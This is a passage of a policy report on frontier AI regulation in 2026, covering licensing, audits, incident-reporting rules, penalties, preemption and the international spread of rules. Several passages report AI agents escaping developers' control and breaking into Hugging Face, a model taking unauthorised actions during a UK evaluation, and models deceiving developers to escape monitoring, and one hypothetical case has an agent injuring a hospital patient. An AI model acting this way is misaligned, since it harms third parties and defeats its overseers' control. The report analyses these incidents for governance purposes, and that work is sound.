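The main argument for approval in advance is that some harms cannot be undone. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Instead of officials having to show that a model is dangerous, often with information that only the developer holds, the developer has to show that it is safe enough, and missing evidence counts against the developer. This gives the developer a reason to run difficult tests that it might otherwise avoid. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argue that voluntary transparency covers only what companies choose to disclose.

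A licence for release would not have prevented the summer's most serious known break-in, because most of the agents that entered Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model during OpenAI's own tests. SAFE would address this more directly by requiring government tests before internal use. But testing can itself be dangerous. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations. A law that required more testing would therefore also need isolation and monitoring rules for both government evaluators and companies.

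Opponents worry most about delay. If ten developers each submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, the government would have about three reviews under way at any time. A well-staffed office could manage that, but fixing a model often requires a second round of tests, and every update could start another review. Delay can harm safety as well as protect it, because companies that could use a model like Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software would also have to wait for it.

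Weak tests make the delays harder to justify. Suppose, hypothetically, that officials review 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Their test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones. They would stop 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and approve one dangerous model. About two thirds of the models they stopped would be safe, and the public might trust the dangerous model they approved more because it had a licence. This problem arises when dangerous models are rare and tests are unreliable. Officials should therefore examine a model that fails more closely before banning it, and approved models still need monitoring after release.

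Critics of licensing also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The biggest developers have the most expertise, so they could help write standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they check also pay them. SAFE's government evaluators would avoid that conflict, but after years of working inside a company, they may come to see its problems as the company does. Rotating them between companies would help, but it would sacrifice some expertise.

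The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss after 2026. An administration could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's, and outsiders might not notice if the technical evidence were too complicated or secret for them to judge. Companies already have reasons to seek favour. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Basu describes Amodei, by contrast, as a "bogeyman" for Trump's movement. A licensing law would give officials a new opportunity to treat a model unfairly, though neither example shows that the government has done so.

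Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the Under Secretary in charge without Senate confirmation, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The department's other under secretaries need confirmation. Confirmation would give senators a chance to reject an obvious loyalist. Published standards and written reasons would make it easier to show that officials had treated two similar models differently.

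Court review offers further protection, but the proposals differ on when it would happen. Anthropic's draft would make officials win in court before they could stop a model, which could take too long if the developer planned to publish the weights that week. The Senate negotiators would let the government act first and the company challenge it afterwards. Alternatively, an order could take effect at once but lapse unless a judge confirmed it within, say, 14 days. This would protect the public during the hearing and limit how long an official could hold back a model for political reasons.

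## Audits, incident reports and penalties

None of the federal bills has become law, so as of December 2026 the main legal checks on a developer's safeguards come from the EU and the states. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident. The EU can also demand access to a model and order changes, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. How far these checks improve safeguards depends on what evidence outsiders can see and what a breach costs the company.

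### What an auditor can examine

Suppose a company promises in its framework that its filter will block at least 95% of a fixed set of 500 dangerous requests, and reports a score of 96%. The table shows what an auditor might find with increasing access.

| What the auditor can examine | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|
| Documents | The framework requires a test, and a signed report gives the score as 96% |
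| Test results | Staff left out the 50 hardest requests, and the score on all 500 is 88% |
| The model itself | The filter blocks only 70% of new requests that the auditor writes |
| Internal use | Engineers run agents on a version of the model with no filter |

An auditor who read only the documents would pass this company. An auditor who saw the test results would find that it had broken a promise, but would need access to the model to find out how well the filter works against requests the company has not seen. Records of internal use also matter because the break-ins of 2026 began inside the developers.

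Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Those materials should include the test results in the example and, because the framework has to address internal use, the records of the engineers' agents. It is less clear that the auditor could insist on running the model, since confirming that the developer performed a test doesn't require repeating it.

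The auditor also assesses only whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, so a small lapse might not count. The outside evaluators in the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, test what the model can do but don't check whether staff followed the company's procedures.

California requires neither. Large developers only have to disclose how far outsiders were involved, which lets readers see which companies avoid outside scrutiny but doesn't make those companies accept it.

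In Illinois, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer only has to keep that version on file, for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years. So officials may see no more of the audit than the public does unless they investigate or sue.

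### Who pays the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer. For example, an auditor who charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years would risk $8 million in future fees by writing a harsh first report.

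A law could reduce this pressure by making companies change auditors every few years, or by having officials assign them. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of its programme, and a state could pay for audits in the same way. None of the laws does any of these things. Companies will also choose their own auditors under the White House accord, which calls for audits a year before Illinois does. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would at least have required verifiers to hold a licence.

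It is hard to find auditors who are both independent and expert in a field this small. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but many people with that expertise have worked for a developer or might want to. An accounting firm would be more independent but might not notice that the company had left out the 50 hardest requests. Illinois also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which cover how to gather evidence and report on it, but not how strong a filter against biological misuse should be.

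### Why California and New York have no audits

As it stood in July 2025, California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly committee that examined the bill said this requirement carried out a recommendation of the governor's working group. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

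The final law does not require audits. A shortage of auditors was a good reason to delay the requirement, which the bill already did, but not to remove it. Lobbying more likely explains the removal, since Winshell reported that lobbying had weakened the law.

New York's legislators also dropped outside evaluation from the RAISE Act. California had already dropped its audit requirement, so New York would have been the only state with one. In 2026, Illinois became the only state to require audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the Illinois act may begin a new phase of AI regulation, and compares its audits to those the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

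### Which incidents a developer must report

An annual audit can come many months after a safeguard has failed. Incident reports are supposed to reach officials much sooner, but only if the event fits the legal definition of an incident.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, deaths and injuries from stolen or altered weights or loss of control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The EU Code requires providers to report several kinds of serious incident, each with its own deadline.

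| Law or code | Type of incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that one has occurred | Department of Financial Services |
| California and New York | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
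| Illinois | Critical safety incident, under the state's own definition | 72 hours after learning of it | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

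The Code gives a provider less time to report a breach than to report a death. This is probably because damage from a breach or a failing power grid can spread while officials wait for the report, and because linking a model to a death may take longer.

New York's shorter deadline also starts earlier. Gluck explains that the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain. The difference matters when engineers need a week to find out whether a model or a human intruder was responsible.

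### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU, California and New York. At noon on 1 March 2027 its staff discover that an agent running on the model has escaped their control and broken into a hospital's medication software. The intrusion has led to a wrong dose that seriously injured one patient. Staff stop the agent within an hour, and nobody else is in danger.

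| Latest date | Who learns of it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | New York's Department of Financial Services | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use |
| 6 March | The EU's AI Office | The breach, the model involved and the company's response |
| 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same basic facts as New York |
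| 16 March | The AI Office | The patient's injury, if the earlier report left it out |
| Next annual report | California's legislature and governor | Anonymised information about the year's incidents |

If the agent still had access to other hospitals, both California and New York would require the company to warn an authority by noon on 2 March. Otherwise, California's officials could be the last to hear, even if the company has its headquarters there. New York can pass the report to other government bodies, but it doesn't have to.

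The public might never learn the company's name. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, bars the Office of Emergency Services from including anything in its annual report that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These rules also don't require the company to tell the hospital, which would have to discover the intrusion itself or rely on the company to disclose it voluntarily.

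If the agent breaks in but the patient is unharmed, the EU deadline for a serious breach still applies. California and New York would probably receive no report, unless the agent had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially increased risk.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 tested this part of the definition. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, it is "far from clear" whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois would have required disclosure. California learned the details because OpenAI and outside investigators published them.

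The definition may have kept far more than one break-in from officials. California later alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing and had publicly disclosed 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of these incidents probably injured nobody, but near misses are the most useful reports for improving safeguards because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

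If a broader definition required developers to report every agent that ignored an instruction, a small office could receive thousands of reports and miss the important ones. Legislators could instead require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is injured. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic incidents, but not every failed test.

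### Powers and maximum fines

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had a series of powers over providers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as steps that escalate:

1. The AI Office requests documents and information, such as model reports and test results.
2. If these are insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it evaluates the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or to the source code.
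3. It requires the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider may also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A vague duty can then become a precise safeguard, as when a company that had promised only "appropriate" monitoring becomes legally bound to a particular kind of monitoring.

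Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal discussion with the provider, before using its formal powers. Delay does not necessarily help the provider. Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

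The states' maximum penalties are far smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on severity. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Gluck lists court orders as a remedy under New York's law but not California's. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its act.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the EU maximum is:

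3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum is $1.2 billion, while California's is $1 million per violation. A court could find several violations, but it would take more than a thousand to approach the EU maximum.

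### Whether fines or reputation matter more

Suppose that company could strengthen a safeguard for €20 million, and thinks it has a 5% chance of receiving the maximum penalty if it does not. The expected fine in the EU is 5% of €1.2 billion, or €60 million, so strengthening the safeguard is worth the cost. In California the expected penalty is $50,000, which is less than the cost of one engineer's work on it. The EU calculation assumes a fine that the Commission has never imposed on a model provider, and regulators seldom start with the maximum.

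In California, damage to a large company's reputation may therefore matter more than the penalty. But a company's reputation suffers only if outsiders learn what happened, and neither state has to publish the incident reports it receives. Reputational damage also has more effect on a company that markets itself as careful than on one that doesn't.

The EU's experience with online platforms suggests that an investigation can change companies' behavior before any fine. The Commission opened proceedings against X, TikTok and others under the Digital Services Act but fined no one in the first year. Christoph says platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality "recalibrated" when they saw the Commission asking questions. He doesn't measure how much they changed, and they may have been responding to the threat of a later fine, since the Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover.

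OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a less encouraging example, because neither bad publicity nor the risk of a $1 million penalty was enough to make the company publish the risk ratings that its own published framework called for. In February a watchdog publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments. In the following months OpenAI released three more models without the ratings.

### The complaints against OpenAI in California

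The watchdog, a nonprofit called the Midas Project, first complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not shown this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

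OpenAI also called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that it did not look ambiguous to him. To win a penalty, the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading of the framework was correct, and then address what the model could do. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

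The second complaint is based on clearer wording. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations in 2026. If a court agreed that there were three, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

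OpenAI says it is "confident" it complies. It assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and gave Astra the highest cybersecurity risk rating, "critical". But the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had just illustrated. This complaint looks stronger than February's because anyone can check whether a system card includes a risk tier.

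California had announced no penalty action under SB 53 over either complaint by early December. It sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but the claims Xinhua lists rely on older law. The state alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of money wrongly obtained, and any profits from the practices.

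Under the older laws, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't have to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident, and he can ask a judge to order the company to change its practices. An order to isolate test environments and monitor agents could improve safeguards more than a $1 million penalty would. Penalties of $2,500 per violation would also reach $1 million after 400 violations, and a court might count each misled customer as a separate violation.

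California's suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and obstructed the investigation that preceded the suit. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If this is true, even subpoenas did not produce the evidence an auditor would need.

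OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, is reportedly also investigating OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

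### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), more than 30 providers received them, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

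The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They may lead the companies to strengthen these safeguards, since a false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

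Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that most of the agents that entered Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and the Act's duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had announced no fine and no order against a model.

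The AI Office's ability to carry out such threats depends partly on staffing. In May, Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has other work, including supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

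The European Commission has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed as lead scientific adviser. It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. A tip from an engineer could direct a small team to a test log it might otherwise never find among the documents of more than 30 providers. But someone would still have to read the log, run the model and defend the conclusion against the company's experts.

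## How requirements spread or are blocked between governments

Few governments have anything like the EU's AI Office, but a handful of companies supply models to most of the world, so a requirement set by the EU or California can change the safeguards that people elsewhere get. Requirements may spread because other legislators copy them, companies follow them everywhere, the same experts advise several governments, or companies and governments make international commitments. In the United States, Congress can block a state's requirements by overriding state law.

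### Copied text

New York is the clearest case of copying. Its RAISE Act at first differed markedly from California's SB 53 in definitions, duties and penalties. In January 2026, legislators introduced an amendment to align the two laws, and it became law in March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". The amendment weakened New York's law by removing its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

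CSIS thinks SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had passed a less controversial version, New York's act and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, quickly moved towards it. The Massachusetts bill adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois copied most of the law but kept the audits that California had dropped.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, also drew on state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that it closely tracked the state laws on frameworks and transparency reports and used California's deadlines for reporting incidents. CSIS traces the draft's licensed private verifiers to laws in Virginia and Connecticut, but the Future of Privacy Forum says the Virginia statute only orders a study of the idea.

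### Companies that follow one rule everywhere

In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment raised the possibility that state rules could "become de facto national standards". A company that sells in every state may find it cheaper to meet the strictest rule everywhere than to run several versions of its product. It is disputed whether rules also spread this way between countries.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises opposing arguments about whether EU requirements for AI will spread to other countries. Christoph argues that EU data protection law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation.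 Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so adapting them to each market would cost too much, and the Code becomes the global baseline for companies that sign it.

Each argument fits some safeguards better than others, as the table shows.

| Requirement | Could a company limit it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Remove hazardous material from training data | Only by training a second model |
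| Protect the weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief could take a copy from any country |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, but it would have to test and maintain two versions |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Yes, by the user's location |
| Vet users | Yes |
| Report incidents to an authority | Yes |

The EU's security duties therefore probably protect people in countries with no AI law, but the incident reports it requires may never reach those countries' officials. The Code's copyright rules also apply to training. Kyrychenko and colleagues give the example of a US developer that trains on a pirate website operated in Ukraine and then cannot sell the model in the EU. Contrary to their account, the Code does not bind every foreign company, but a signatory would have to keep such a site out of the training data for a model that it sells everywhere.

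Access is much easier to divide. The US export control directive of June 2026 separated users of the same two Anthropic models by citizenship.

### Shared experts and international commitments

Some of the same people were involved in both California's and the EU's rules. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing the group that drafted the EU Code's risk-reduction measures. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the California report that led to SB 53. CSIS adds that state legislators coordinated with each other, that many of the same civil society groups took part in both processes, and that the same few companies lobbied everywhere. People from the Global South were largely absent.

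International commitments have spread ideas more successfully than they have spread binding duties. According to Schwab and colleagues, the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 was the first multilateral agreement to single out the most advanced AI systems. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised the safety frameworks that California later made compulsory. The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024 and covers AI systems in general. Eight of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied negotiated or signed it, but none gained a duty specific to general-purpose models by doing so.

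### Testing the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. CSIS doubts that this effect explains why the frontier laws resemble one another. It notes that the first influential document was President Biden's executive order, whose compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. SB 1047 also went further than the AI Act, and experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. By its account, the texts evolved together between 2023 and 2025 as the same people and companies worked on all of them.

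This evidence counts strongly against the idea that the states simply imported EU rules. The differences between the laws also count against it, because states importing those rules would probably have adopted the threshold of 10^25 operations or the duty to consider manipulation, and they adopted neither. But CSIS relies on the order of events and on who took part, and does not trace particular clauses from one draft to the next. Experts who worked on both texts could have brought European ideas to California as easily as Californian ideas to Europe. CSIS also has a reason to prefer its account, since it is urging a federal government that dislikes regulation to build on these laws and not to see them as "importing EU-style rules".

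The Brussels effect is easier to find outside the United States. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's latest text for an AI bill closely followed the EU AI Act. An expert reviewer said Switzerland has no rules of its own because it relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU. However, other countries have mostly adopted the Act's rules for high-risk uses. Outside the EU, only South Korea has put a comparable test of a model's capability into binding law.

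### Attempts to override the states

A federal law can preempt state requirements, canceling them before they spread. The first attempt, in the 2025 budget bill, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters cut it to five years as a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. That is difficult while Congress has passed no law on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois completed their laws that year.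 The threat to funding may have discouraged other states from starting to legislate, but that would be hard to detect.

The draft Great American AI Act would have given the federal government a much stronger basis for blocking state laws. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates the development of an AI model". It exempted general laws and rules on what happens after a model's release, such as how a company offers a chatbot to the public. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois most.

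Many duties are hard to place on either side of that line. A duty to secure unreleased weights looks like regulation of development, while a duty to report an accident involving a released model might survive. A rule that chatbots must not encourage self-harm concerns a product, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. Courts would have had to decide these cases. California could probably still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because its claims rest on general consumer and nuisance law.

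The draft would have strengthened some checks and removed others. Private verifiers would have assessed large developers every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires, and developers might have had to report an incident even if it harmed nobody. But they would have had longer to report most incidents than New York allows, and the draft's definition of an incident left out models deceiving their developers to escape monitoring.

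Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The shorter FRONTIER Act of July kept a preemption clause. ARI objected that the clause would take effect immediately, while the market of private verifiers meant to oversee companies would take years to set up. If the clause had cancelled Illinois's audits before federal verifiers were ready, nobody would have been legally required to audit the developers in the meantime.

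By December, the revised FRONTIER Act and the two other main bills all left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift may not last, because the draft senators were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

The sponsors of the June draft argued for a single national rule in a joint article, saying that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so a person's protection should not depend on where they live. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, they added that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer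 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). There is also a democratic argument that if companies follow California's rules everywhere, Californian voters choose the rules for everyone else.

For now, the differences between the three state laws place a modest burden on frontier developers. The laws are so similar that a company can write one framework for all of them and meet the shortest reporting deadline. The burden would grow quickly if several states required different tests of the same filter, or if one state banned a safeguard that another required.

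Under a federal minimum, every developer would have to meet the national standard, and states could demand more. CSIS values states' ability to try out approaches that Congress can later adopt. Illinois's audits, for instance, will produce evidence on whether such audits find anything, which a uniform national rule without audits would have prevented. A minimum also limits the damage if Congress sets a weak standard or a federal agency stops enforcing it, whereas a single national rule would prevent states from requiring more than the weak standard. However, under a minimum, companies never have one final list of duties, and the strictest large state may still decide what they do nationwide.

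### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China regulates these models mainly for the content they produce and the risks they pose to state security. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, prohibit output that undermines state power or national security, which gives developers strong reasons to filter political content. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they give developers little reason to control their own internal use.

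In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

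South Korea's requirements come closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, together with a January 2026 decree, requires risk assessment and management for models that meet three conditions: they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, they use state-of-the-art technology, and their potential effect is sufficiently severe. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, which the EU would presume to pose systemic risk, would not be covered. Schwab and colleagues found that the act does not name any catastrophic harm, such as biological weapons, or create a channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice that might partly close the reporting gap was out for consultation in the summer of 2026.

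Japan's 2025 AI promotion act asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties for refusing. Japan's firmest requirements are in a 2026 guideline on government purchasing, which requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and after a major model update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey".

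The United Kingdom has no law specific to frontier models, but its AI Security Institute tests them for dangerous capabilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. The institute has no statutory mandate, can test only the models that companies submit, and cannot order changes. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The UK's binding rules that affect general-purpose AI are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and neither imposes duties on model developers.

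### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published what they believe is the first provision-by-provision comparison of general-purpose AI rules across jurisdictions without a frontier developer. The study covers 20 "middle powers", including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, where no domestic company had trained a model above California's compute threshold. This criterion excluded the United States and China.

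Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI, or if it responded to a risk specific to such models. Any provision on loss of control or help with CBRN weapons counted automatically. The researchers coded each relevant section by subject, legal force and who had to act. They recorded an absence only after completing the search and sending the results to an outside expert. They found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, and confirmed 205 absences. An AI model helped extract most of the records, and researchers checked each one against the original text.

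| Subject | Jurisdictions with their own provisions | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of systemic risk | 16 | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | 16 | Only 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 18 | 56% of the 127 prohibitions do not mention how anyone would detect a breach |
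| Serious incident reporting | 10 | 19 of 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report |

Eleven jurisdictions cover all four subjects, including France and Germany, which are counted because EU law applies to them. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding ones. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Comprehensive bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose testing and risk duties on developers, but none has passed.

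Most of the prohibitions, 90 of them, ban a use of AI, while 24 ban a capability and 13 ban an outcome. Only one addresses CBRN weapons and none addresses offensive hacking, though the study left out military and national security law, which might contain such bans. A ban on a use takes effect after someone misuses AI, so it gives a developer less reason to test a model before release than a ban on a capability would.

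Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. No jurisdiction has a body that combines reports from different companies, so nobody would be responsible for noticing the same fault in several models.

The study is inconsistent about whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Its abstract says none does, but its detailed findings identify such a duty in Article 30 of South Korea's act. The EU scores high partly because the researchers drew some of their categories from the AI Act. They also coded what the texts require, not what happens in practice, so Japan may look weaker than it is.

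Even with those limits, the study is strong evidence that governments have copied the topics of model regulation much more than the duties it imposes. A developer selling the same model in all 20 jurisdictions would be legally required to assess it for severe risks only in the EU and, if it met the three conditions, South Korea. The other governments could still benefit from the EU's powers. Iradukunda suggests that a country keep its own database of serious incidents and share it with the AI Office, which can investigate the provider. The office could order changes only for the EU market, but a developer that fixed the fault by retraining its model would probably sell the repaired version everywhere.

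## What developers have changed, and how much of it the law explains

Since 2023 the leading developers have rewritten their safety frameworks, opened unreleased models to government testers and built stronger filters. They might have done much of this without the law. To credit a law with a safeguard, one has to show that the company adopted the safeguard after it could foresee the legal duty, that companies under the law changed more than companies outside it, and that nothing else, such as an incident, a customer's demand or a competitor's example, explains the change better.

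That test is hard to apply here. The EU's rules for AI models became law a year before they took effect, and California debated SB 1047 in 2024, so a company might have acted long before any deadline. The companies outside the laws are mostly Chinese or smaller, and they differ from the covered companies in many ways besides their legal duties. The summer's break-ins also came within weeks of the AI Office gaining its powers, so a change in autumn 2026 could be a response to either.

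The answer also depends on the kind of change one looks for. A company changes a document when it promises a filter in its framework, and changes its process when a committee starts reviewing the filter's test results before each release. The public is better protected only if the filter stops more attacks.

### Fuller frameworks

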